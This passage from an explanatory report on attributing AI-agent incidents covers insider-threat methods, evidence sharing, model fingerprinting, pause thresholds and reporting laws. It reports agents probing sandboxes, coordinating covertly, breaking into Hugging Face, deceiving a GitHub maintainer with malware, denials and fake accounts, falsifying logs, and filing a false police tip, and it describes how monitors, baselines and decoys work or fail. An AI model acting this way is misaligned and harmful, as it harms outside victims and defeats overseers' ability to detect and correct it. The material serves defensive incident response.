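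Legitimate access makes detection much slower. North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, went undetected for a median of 122 days. They log in with accounts the company gave them and do at least some of the work. By the time an employer finds out, a SOC that deletes its logs after 90 days has usually lost the records of how the infiltration began. Mandiant therefore recommends keeping logs for longer.

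### Baselines and peers

CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who have collected more than 3,000 insider cases since 2001, publish the best-known guidance on insiders. The seventh edition of their *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) counts both accidental and deliberate harm as insider threats.

One of their central methods is to compare behaviour with a baseline, a record of what is normal for a person, a role or a department. The monitoring system records which files an employee opens, from where and at what hours, and security analysts investigate departures from the pattern. They can also compare the employee with colleagues in the same job. In one of the guide's cases, a financial analyst came to the office every Sunday and copied about 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive each time, taking more than two million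 over two years. The employer had noticed the Sunday visits but thought the analyst was working hard.

Agents are in some ways easier to monitor than employees. A developer can record every tool call without invading an agent's privacy, although the records may expose private information about the staff who instruct it. Comparison with peers can also be much fairer, because hundreds of runs may have the same task, tools and model, while employees' jobs differ. If 599 of 600 such runs each make fewer than 50 requests to the package server and one makes 4,000, an analyst can investigate that run first. The runs should also have the same reasoning budget, because OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

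But a run may last only a few hours, so it has no past behavior to compare with. The baseline has to belong to the task or the model instead, and models change constantly. During training, Tuesday's model is slightly different from Monday's. If a developer resets the baseline for each checkpoint, it will never have much data, but if it keeps the old one, it will get false alarms whenever a new model works differently.

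A baseline that updates itself avoids both problems but creates a worse one, because it can adjust to misbehavior that increases gradually. OpenAI reviewed part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents' forbidden probing of their surroundings became more common as training went on. A self-updating baseline could have treated each small increase as normal. Axelsson described a deliberate version of this in 2000, in which an attacker gradually trains the detector to classify the attack as ordinary activity.

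A baseline measured from current activity may also be contaminated from the start, because, as Gardner and colleagues warn, it can include unnoticed attacks as normal activity. At OpenAI, a baseline from June would have included the message board.

Comparing a run with its peers fails in a similar way when many copies misbehave together. If 400 of 600 runs use a message board, using it looks normal and the other 200 runs look odd. The developer then needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the agents do, such as a list of permitted destinations written before the test.

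The usual signs of an AI attacker are little help inside an AI company. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists parallel activity, repeated actions, invented details in logs and routes that a human attacker wouldn't take. Hugging Face could use these signs to recognise that it was dealing with an agent, but at OpenAI thousands of harmless runs would show some of them too.

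### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. A bank may require two officials to sign a large check, and a software company may require a second engineer to approve a change. Gardner and colleagues argue that employees are less likely to do harm if they first have to find an accomplice. Asking a colleague to help with a theft is risky because the colleague may refuse and report it.

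This reasoning does not apply well to copies of one model. OpenAI trained its internal research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. It later found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to work together during training, even when their official collaboration tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

Suppose a reviewing agent misses one harmful change in ten. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate but its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both will miss one in 100. If the second is a copy that makes the same mistakes, the pair still misses about one in ten, even though the log contains two approvals. A model from another developer would be a better second reviewer, though similar training may give it some of the same blind spots. For the most sensitive steps, such as granting administrator rights, it's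 safer to require approval by a person or a fixed rule that no agent can change.

The guide pairs separation of duties with least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. Employees tend to accumulate access as they change jobs because nobody removes their old permissions. Access is easier to manage for agents than for people because a run has one task and a definite end. The harness can give the run a short list of permissions and cancel them all when the run ends.

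### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or password that has no real use, so any access to it needs an explanation. In the 1980s the astronomer Clifford Stoll planted fake military documents on a laboratory computer in California to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace him. The intruder was a German hacker selling secrets to the KGB.

Decoys address the base-rate problem because ordinary work rarely sets them off, so they produce few false alarms. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environments, though it hasn't described them. For attribution, the most useful design is probably a different decoy in every sandbox. For example, the harness could put a unique fake cloud key in run 8812's container and record it. If somebody later tries that key, even from another network, the developer knows which sandbox it came from. As with a real credential, this doesn't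 prove that run 8812 used it.

Decoys are harder to use with AI agents. A coding agent may open every file in a folder to find its way around, so an alarm should go off only when the agent tries to use a decoy, not when it reads one. In a hacking test, the agent is supposed to try any password it finds, so a decoy has to point to something clearly outside the exercise, such as an administrator account on the package server. Decoys can also spoil a test if the agent spends its time on a fake key instead of the task. A model that meets similar decoys in thousands of training runs could learn to recognize and avoid them, so developers should vary the decoys and keep some out of training.

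Potential victims can use decoys too. If Hugging Face had planted a fake token in the public dataset where OpenAI's agents found working ones on July 10, it might have received a warning most of a day before the agents obtained secrets from its production systems. But strangers also collect exposed tokens, so this decoy would have set off many more false alarms than one inside a private network.

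### Motive and background

Insider-threat programmes use a lot of information that has nothing to do with computers. Gardner and colleagues' guide lists 40 data sources, 15 of them non-technical, including background checks, disciplinary records, travel reports and performance reviews. Malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, so the guide recommends reviewing the past 90 days of an employee's activity when they resign.

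Almost none of these personal indicators has an equivalent for an agent. An agent has no debts or plans to join a competitor, and all copies of the same model have the same background. The closest equivalent is a disciplinary record, since a developer can keep a list of what each checkpoint did in earlier runs. That list could raise or lower suspicion of a model, but it wouldn't help the developer tell which of two runs of that model caused an incident.

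The state of the task is a better lead. OpenAI found that forbidden probing was especially common when tools or internet access the agent expected were missing or broken, and unsolved tasks dominated the message board. An investigator with a long list of candidate runs could therefore start with long runs on unsolved tasks, particularly those with many failed tool calls. This only helps order the list, because many agents get stuck without doing any harm.

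### Should a developer treat its agents as insiders?

In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue that insider risk should cover AI systems as well as people. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by using legitimate access in ways that could cause harm, and suggest that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". Organizations already check people before trusting them and monitor them afterward, and could do the same with AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance advises treating every agent as a privileged insider with strict limits.

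The practical case for treating AI agents as insiders is strong. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, points out in *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat* that agents often have all the permissions of the employee using them and can act without approval. Calling an agent an insider gives it an owner within the company and a place in existing monitoring. Vendors have begun to adapt their products, and TechRepublic's *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* names Exabeam among the companies extending behavior analytics from staff to software.

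Some of the analogy's assumptions also don't hold for agents. An investigator who looks for a motive to betray may rule out a run that caused the incident just by carrying out its task. The prospect of dismissal or prison can deter employees, but nobody has shown that the threat of punishment would deter a run. Companies are rightly slow to accuse an employee on weak evidence, because a false accusation can ruin a career. Pausing a run by mistake mostly costs money, so a developer that is equally cautious about pausing runs will act too late.

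Unlike an employer investigating a person, a developer can also replay a run from just before the harm, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Martin and Mercer expected AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones because AI can take in more information and learn to avoid detection. The incidents of 2026 only partly support this. Some of OpenAI's agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning, which human spies rarely do, and they were hard to find largely because nobody was reading that reasoning. More capable models may be less open about their plans.

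On balance, the comparison with insiders is useful for controlling access and monitoring agents, but it is a poor guide to suspicion. It also describes only the developer's side of an incident. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outsiders using stolen passwords. An insider-threat team at OpenAI that watched only for damage to its own company would have had no reason to look for the agents at Hugging Face.

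## Whose agent is it when a partner, a customer or an intruder runs the model?

An insider-threat team watches the people and software inside its own organization, but many agents that run on a developer's models work for somebody else. Outside evaluators test the models, customers use them through the developer's service, and anybody can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Even if the university library could prove which model had copied its catalogue, it wouldn't know who the operator was. The operator is the person or organization that chooses the task, runs the harness and decides what the agent can reach.

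### Who holds the evidence

| Operator | Transcript | Network logs | Account records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which knows who submitted the job |
| An outside evaluator | Evaluator has the harness's record, developer has the model calls | Evaluator | Developer knows the evaluator's account, evaluator knows who started the run |
| A customer of the developer's service | Customer has the harness's record, developer has the model calls for as long as it keeps them | Customer or its cloud provider | Developer has sign-up, payment and login details |
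| Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Operator, if it keeps one | Operator or its cloud provider | Cloud provider, if the operator rents machines |

In the second and third rows, the developer has more information than the table shows. The harness usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so the developer can reconstruct most of what the agent asked for and what came back, even if the commands ran on a partner's machines. The developer can't tell which address the traffic came from, or what a script did after the harness stopped reporting on it.

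If a developer searches complete records of its model calls and finds no match for a reported attack, the agent was probably running on another company's model. The developer of an open-weight model learns nothing from such a search, because private copies of the model don't send it any records.

### How the UK AI Security Institute caught its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, had all the network logs for its own tests and found its incident in about three days. Anthropic took months to find the four incidents in a partner's environment. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It used Claude Mythos 5 in 43 of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters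 against cyberattacks.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes. The team found that Mythos 5 had submitted a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

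The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Tor hid AISI's address from GitHub but made the traffic conspicuous at AISI, where a test had little reason to use an anonymity network. An ordinary connection to GitHub would have stood out much less, because AISI had given agents internet access to download tools. General monitoring raised the alert, rather than a system built to watch the evaluation, so the quick discovery was partly luck.

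The people affected had little chance of working out who was responsible. When a GitHub user warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second fake account to vouch for the code, according to Willison's (2026) summary of AISI's technical report. To the project's maintainers, the two accounts would have looked like a dishonest programmer and a supporter.

AISI knew from the start whose runs these were but still had to work out which runs had done what. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, it reviewed more than 212,000 messages and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run.

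The GitHub accounts were unreliable evidence of which run had acted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent published its account's login so that other agents taking the test could use it, and later left them written instructions. Other agents found and used what it had left. GitHub's records would therefore show a single account for activity that AISI's transcripts showed came from several runs. Because the login was public, a stranger could also have used the account, and GitHub might then have attributed the stranger's actions to AISI.

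After the warning, the agent also rewrote the history of its code change, so the public page no longer showed everything it had done. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that companies should ask whether agents need permission to edit systems that may later become evidence.

Later on July 28, AISI, the evaluator, briefed the authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Before publishing its findings, AISI told GitHub, and the two organizations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) credited two outside testing partners with identifying incidents that involved its models. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, by contrast, the developer had informed the evaluator.

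AISI had the commands and the network logs, but at first Anthropic's service gave it only a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller model. At one point the smaller model stopped summarizing and wrote that it wouldn't help with social engineering or the evasion of security measures, then resumed. AISI took this refusal as support for its view that the hidden reasoning was deceptive. The refusal also left a gap in the transcript where the full text would have been particularly useful to an investigator.

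The two organizations later closed this gap by agreement. A few researchers on each side could study unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked from redacted versions (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* appeared on October 23, 2026, almost three months after the alert. Companies that agree on such terms before a test begins could start a joint investigation on the first day.

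### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

On August 31, Anthropic asked its partners to use an isolated sandbox and to specify in each prompt which targets, actions and networks the test covers. Partners should phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A monitor given the same scope should read the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the agent goes outside that scope.

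A written scope helps with attribution because it gives both sides the same standard for deciding whether an action was part of the test. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. An investigator can establish from the transcripts what the agent did, but needs other sources to work out what AISI meant to permit.

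Keeping the API keys outside the sandbox prevents an agent from publishing them, so the developer can also be more confident that calls made with the partner's key came from the partner's harness.

Another requirement is that, before an evaluation, partners have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision. The resulting alarms and transcripts will look almost exactly like those of a real escape. Partners should label these runs clearly, or someone searching old transcripts months later may report an authorized rehearsal as an incident.

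The requirements don't oblige the partner to notify Anthropic of an incident, and Anthropic doesn't ask for anything that would link its records to the partner's. The partner could send its own run ID with every model call, so that an entry in its gateway log could be matched to the corresponding calls in Anthropic's records. It could also register with Anthropic the public addresses it uses for tests, so that Anthropic would know which partner to contact if a victim complained about one of them.

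By October 1, AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### When a customer is the operator

Unlike evaluators, a customer who uses a model for crime has no contract and no reason to cooperate, so the developer has to work mainly from account records and model calls.

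In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and authorities.

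Single conversations would have misled an investigator. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were doing defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Account records let an investigator put the jobs back together. A password check looks suspicious if the same customer scanned the same company an hour earlier and sorted its stolen files that evening. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

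Anthropic could also tell from the pattern of use how people and software had divided the work. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Claude received far more data than it wrote, which suggested to Anthropic that it was analyzing stolen material instead of explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated from such figures that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

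This evidence makes it very unlikely that the agents were Anthropic's own. The requests came through customer accounts, and humans outside the company chose the targets and approved the important steps. An internal run would have had a job record and a container on Anthropic's machines.

The evidence is weaker on what happened to the victims. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude was used. Claude also often exaggerated its findings or made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so a transcript in which it reports a theft doesn't prove that one occurred. Anthropic says it validated a handful of break-ins but doesn't say how.

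The public evidence about who was behind the accounts is weaker still. Anthropic published no network addresses, file fingerprints or account details, and didn't explain why it considered the group Chinese or state-sponsored. BleepingComputer, in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), attributed much of security researchers' skepticism to the lack of technical indicators. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating what its model had done.

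The criticism affects Anthropic's claim about China more than its claim that somebody used Claude to attack 30 organizations. Anthropic is in the best position to know about the attacks because it has the prompts. But sign-up details and prompts rarely show that a government is paying the user. That conclusion usually depends on other evidence, such as servers that the same group used in earlier attacks. Anthropic may have had such evidence and withheld it to protect its methods or the victims. Even so, outsiders can't check the claim about China, and companies that never heard from Anthropic had nothing to search for in their own logs.

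### When a developer wrongly blames itself

After the incidents of 2026, "one of our agents did it" is believable enough that a developer may accept it too quickly. Suppose an outsider steals an evaluation team's API key and a copy of the team's harness. The outsider's agent then has the same model, instructions and tools as the team's agents, and its calls appear under the team's account. To an analyst, the transcript will look like an ordinary internal evaluation in which the agent attacked a library.

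The content of the prompts can't settle the matter. An outsider can write anything there, including the developer's name or a real run number, just as the spies told Claude that they were security testers. The analyst needs records that the outsider couldn't copy:

1. The scheduler's log should show that the run existed and was still active at the time of the call.
2. The model service's log should show that the call came from an address inside the developer's network.
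3. The host's log should show a container in which the requested commands actually ran.
4. The gateway's log should show the connection to the victim.

In the library case, the harness's prompt might include the run number 8812, even though the scheduler's log shows that run 8812 ended at 01:50, 24 minutes before the first request reached the library. If the model calls also came from a rented server abroad, the incident involved the developer's model but not the developer's run.

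The check becomes harder if the intruder works from inside the developer's network, because the address and the gateway record will match. The analyst then has to find out whether the harness started the program that made the connection. The type of harness, such as the security-research harness that Hugging Face noticed, is weak evidence because many organizations can use the same type.

A developer that wrongly accepts blame will shut down its evaluations and study its model's behavior while the real intruder keeps a working key. It may also tell the victim that no human had hostile intentions, which could lead the victim to relax too early. A criminal who understands this has a reason to make an attack look like a runaway test, for instance by opening files related to well-known benchmarks. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 is known to have involved such a deception, but the public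 reports are detailed enough for someone to imitate those incidents.

### Can a model be recognized from its output?

A victim could at least narrow the search if the style of a message or the pattern of an attack showed which model produced it. Researchers can do this well with ordinary prose. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Much of the signal remained after another model rewrote or translated the text.

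Closely related models are harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues tried the same approach on four sizes of one Qwen model, accuracy fell to about 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A developer faces this harder problem when it tries to tell which of its own checkpoints wrote a message.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends a chatbot or other application as few as eight carefully chosen questions and uses the answers to identify which of 42 model versions is behind it, with over 95 percent accuracy. The method needs a service that will answer questions, but a victim usually finds only logs after the intruder has gone.

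Both error rates come from conditions that favor the classifier. The five-way classifier has to choose one of its five models, so it will give a confident answer even for text from a sixth. Intruding agents also leave behind mostly commands, and a simple command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, can be written in only a few ways. The emails and GitHub comments from the AISI incident would be better material, but few attacks produce so much prose. Hugging Face had a long log of the intruder's actions and still couldn't name the model on July 16.

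An agent's behavior is a less distinctive clue than one might expect. During AISI's tests, a GPT-5.6 Sol run and four separate Mythos 5 runs all used public tunneling services to make their attack tools reachable from the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues later put several models in a simulation of the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. Six of the seven models they compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack even in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

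The models did differ in the justifications they gave. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 most often gave clearly invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Among runs that continued the attack, the share in which the model considered real-world harm ranged from 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model. An investigator can measure these differences in rates over many runs, but not in a single incident. Much of the evidence is also in the model's private reasoning, which a victim never receives.

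Even certainty about which model was used would not show who was running it. Suppose an expert proves that the library's intruder ran on a certain commercial model. During those 17 minutes, the developer had 2,000 runs of its own using that model with web access, and its customers had 38,000. The match rules out other companies' models but does not distinguish among these 40,000 runs. If each is equally likely to be responsible, the chance that the intruder was one of the developer's own runs is 2,000 / 40,000, or 5 percent.

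A match narrows the list of suspects much more when few people have the model. Only OpenAI's staff were supposed to be using the internal research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had been able to recognize it, the only suspects left would have been OpenAI and anyone who had broken into OpenAI. But outsiders can't train a classifier on a model they have never had access to, so only the developer could have made that match.

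### Which questions get easier when the suspect is oneself

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divided attribution into three levels. The technical level covers how the attack worked, the operational level covers the whole operation, including its stages, its targets and the kind of attacker it required, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan were writing about states. They argued that attribution is a matter of degree and depends on the skill and time that investigators can spend on it.

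A developer can answer technical questions much more easily when it investigates its own run, because the transcript shows the agent's commands and the replies to them. A victim has to infer the attacker's commands from their effects. The developer has only part of this advantage when a customer runs the model, as Anthropic found with the spies, and none when someone else runs an open-weight copy.

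Operational questions are also easier to answer, because the developer can look up what the agent was supposed to do. Hugging Face had to deduce from a few datasets the intruder had opened that it was interested in a hacking test, whereas OpenAI had the test's settings. This advantage shrinks when agents from different runs cooperate, because no single task description covers what they decided to do together.

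The strategic question of who was behind an incident becomes simpler, because the developer can ask the engineer who started the job and doesn't have to link the person at a keyboard to a foreign government. The other strategic question, why it happened, may become harder. Someone investigating a spy agency's hack can assume that somebody wanted the stolen files, but nobody at AISI wanted Mythos 5 to deceive a programmer. AISI wrote in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent had written that "GitHub is genuinely real" and had still treated the project's developers as part of the exercise.

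In the later simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. An investigator therefore can't explain the attack just by establishing what the model was told.

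A developer investigating itself also has a conflict of interest that the governments Rid and Buchanan describe don't have in the same form. The developer may prefer to blame an evaluator's configuration, while the evaluator may prefer to blame the model. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the records of these incidents are held by parties with different interests in how others interpret them. A reviewer such as METR can correct for this only if it receives both sides' records, because the developer's transcripts and the evaluator's network logs may support different conclusions when read separately.

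## How sure must a developer be before it stops runs and tells others?

A developer has to make some decisions before it knows whose agent it is dealing with, because comparing two organizations' records can take weeks and an agent can break into a company in an afternoon. How sure the developer needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### What a mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the developer's own agent is responsible. W is the loss from acting when it isn't, and M is the loss from failing to act when it is. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p is greater than W / (W + M). The loss figures in this table are invented.

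| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly (W) | Cost of failing to act (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the suspected runs | $100,000 | $1,900,000 | 5% |
| Tell the possible victim "this may have been us" | $200,000 | $600,000 | 25% |
| Announce it publicly | $9,500,000 | $500,000 | 95% |

Pausing a run needlessly wastes computing time and may spoil a test, but a run left active can break into more systems. If the developer privately warns the victim and is wrong, the victim's investigators pursue the wrong suspect for a few days. A mistaken public confession is much worse, because it helps the real intruder and is hard to retract. Waiting another day to announce does little harm if the victim already knows.

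That last assumption fails when there are victims the developer can't identify. If an agent has published a malicious software package that strangers are installing, there may be more victims each day the developer stays silent. If this raises M in the last row to $9.5 million, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Even then, the developer can publish the package's name and a warning at once and work out later who made it.

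Some private warnings don't need attribution either. On July 20, before OpenAI knew that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it told the company about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face needed to replace those credentials no matter who had taken them.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule with a low threshold for pausing. Its AI monitors are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as one about a breached security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end the experiment, and OpenAI is building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

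The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. If "conclusively" means 95 percent sure that the alert is false, staff will pause the run whenever there is more than a 5 percent chance that the alert is real, as in the invented table.

However, staff may call an alert "false" even when it is accurate. The June 27 alert was accurate, but a responder could still have dismissed it because a hacking test is bound to involve port sweeps. Staff need to ask whether the task permitted the activity. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviors that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between runs. Under such a list, the message board alone should have been enough to require escalation.

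The rule also covers only alerts from OpenAI's own monitors, so no one would have been paged about Hugging Face's announcement of July 16. A developer needs a similar rule for outside reports. For example, the rule could require someone to search the developer's recent runs within a day of a report that AI agents have attacked a company.

Anthropic's new classifier, described in its August post on alignment and security, stops a task before anyone has reviewed it. Automatic stopping suits narrow, clear-cut events such as unexpected internet access, where a false alarm stops only one task. Anthropic's staff also used a low threshold in July, when they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations because Claude, in Anthropic's words, "may have" reached the internet.

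The more runs a pause would affect, the surer a developer should be before ordering it. Stopping one evaluation disrupts little work, but OpenAI went much further on July 25, five days after matching its evidence with Hugging Face's. It stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of the models derived from it. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, so that responders can stop a group of runs without stopping everything.

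Pausing a run is usually better than ending it, because a paused container keeps its processes and memory for investigators. Restarting should require more confidence than pausing, and the developer should be confident that it has fixed the cause. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Its new protocol will specify who may pause activity, who coordinates notices to affected parties and who approves a restart.

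### From 2 percent to 99 percent

Suppose a software company announces that AI agents have broken into its systems. Before looking at the details, a developer that runs hacking tests estimates a 1 in 50 chance that its own agents did it. That makes the odds 1 to 49, and for each clue, the developer multiplies them by the figure in the table's second column. All the numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | Times likelier if the agents are the developer's | Odds | Probability |
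|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| The attack happened during one of the developer's tests | 5 | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| The intruder opened only files related to that test | 20 | 100 to 49 | 67% |
| The company's logs contain the name of the developer's internal server | 50 | 5,000 to 49 | 99% |

Under the thresholds in the earlier table, the developer should pause the test after the first clue, contact the company after the second, and make a public statement after the third.

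The result depends on the starting probability. If the developer had started at 1 in 500, the same three clues would have raised it to only about 91 percent, which isn't enough for the announcement. The multipliers are also easy to exaggerate. A developer that runs hacking tests every day learns almost nothing from an attack coinciding with one of them. It can check for this by counting how many other recent attacks that it certainly didn't cause also happened during its tests.

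As with alerts, multiplying is valid only if the clues are independent. Learning the first clue must not change how likely the second would be if the developer's agents were the intruder, or how likely it would be if somebody else was.

Clues from one leaked file fail this test. Suppose the second clue is a stolen password, the third is the name of a storage account, and both come from a file that somebody posted on the internet. Any intruder who found the file would have both, so the account name might be only twice as likely, instead of 50 times as likely, if the agents are the developer's. The odds become 200 to 49, or about 80 percent. If the account name adds no evidence, the probability stays at 67 percent.

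In either case, the developer should keep helping the victim, but it should not say publicly that its agents caused the incident until it has evidence from another source, such as a tool call in one of its own transcripts.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model falsely claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

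The agent's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, so an investigator who checked the run only against them might have found no violation.

The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the entry in the site's records, which confirmed Anthropic's account but could hardly have led them to Anthropic.

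Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and took another nine days to notify the police. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detection. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), most of the cases Anthropic disclosed that week came from the transcript review it had begun in July and later widened beyond cybersecurity tests. Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as its earlier break-ins, then for milder ones. It probably found the tip in this second pass. Searching for the worst cases first was reasonable, but it meant that a false statement to the police could go unnoticed for weeks in a stored transcript.

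The nine days are harder to defend, because attribution is easy when a transcript contains the website, the form and the words the model typed. In July, Anthropic began contacting hacked organizations within four days of starting its search. It may have spent the extra time in October checking related cases, since some involved other government websites, but it could have sent the police a short warning first.

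Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That turned out to be right for the tip, but only the police could check whether detectives had acted on it. When the harm depends on facts only the victim can check, a developer shouldn't wait until it has judged the severity by itself.

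The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and it is changing its training. Rijo adds that Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case it had described.

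Public statements can also be misunderstood. The same Straits Times article lists the White House among the organizations affected, but Anthropic had written only that it briefed the White House.

### What the law requires, and when the clock starts

Reporting laws differ in what they count as an incident, how long they allow and which event starts the clock.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Time limit | Clock starts when |
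|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | A "safety incident" | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
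| The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A breach of personal data that poses a risk to people | 72 hours | The organization responsible for the data becomes aware of the breach |
| California's consumer breach law | Theft of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days | The business discovers the breach or receives notice of it |

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens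 outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

The Philadelphia tip fits none of these. The Hugging Face intrusion might fit the last one, because some agents falsified their tool-call records, but a lawyer could dispute nearly every part of it.

New York's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred. That is later than "reasonable belief", possibly by the whole length of an investigation.

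In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines that start when a developer links the incident to its own model. OpenAI knew on July 16 that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, but it didn't link its own models to the break-in until July 20. If the code applied, OpenAI's five days would have started on July 20. It is less clear whether the code applied to the research prototype, because the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market.

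Ordinary breach laws put the main reporting duty on the organization that held the data, so they would bind Hugging Face more clearly than OpenAI. Reports under the two state AI laws and the European code go to government bodies, so a developer could meet its deadline without telling the organization its agent had broken into.

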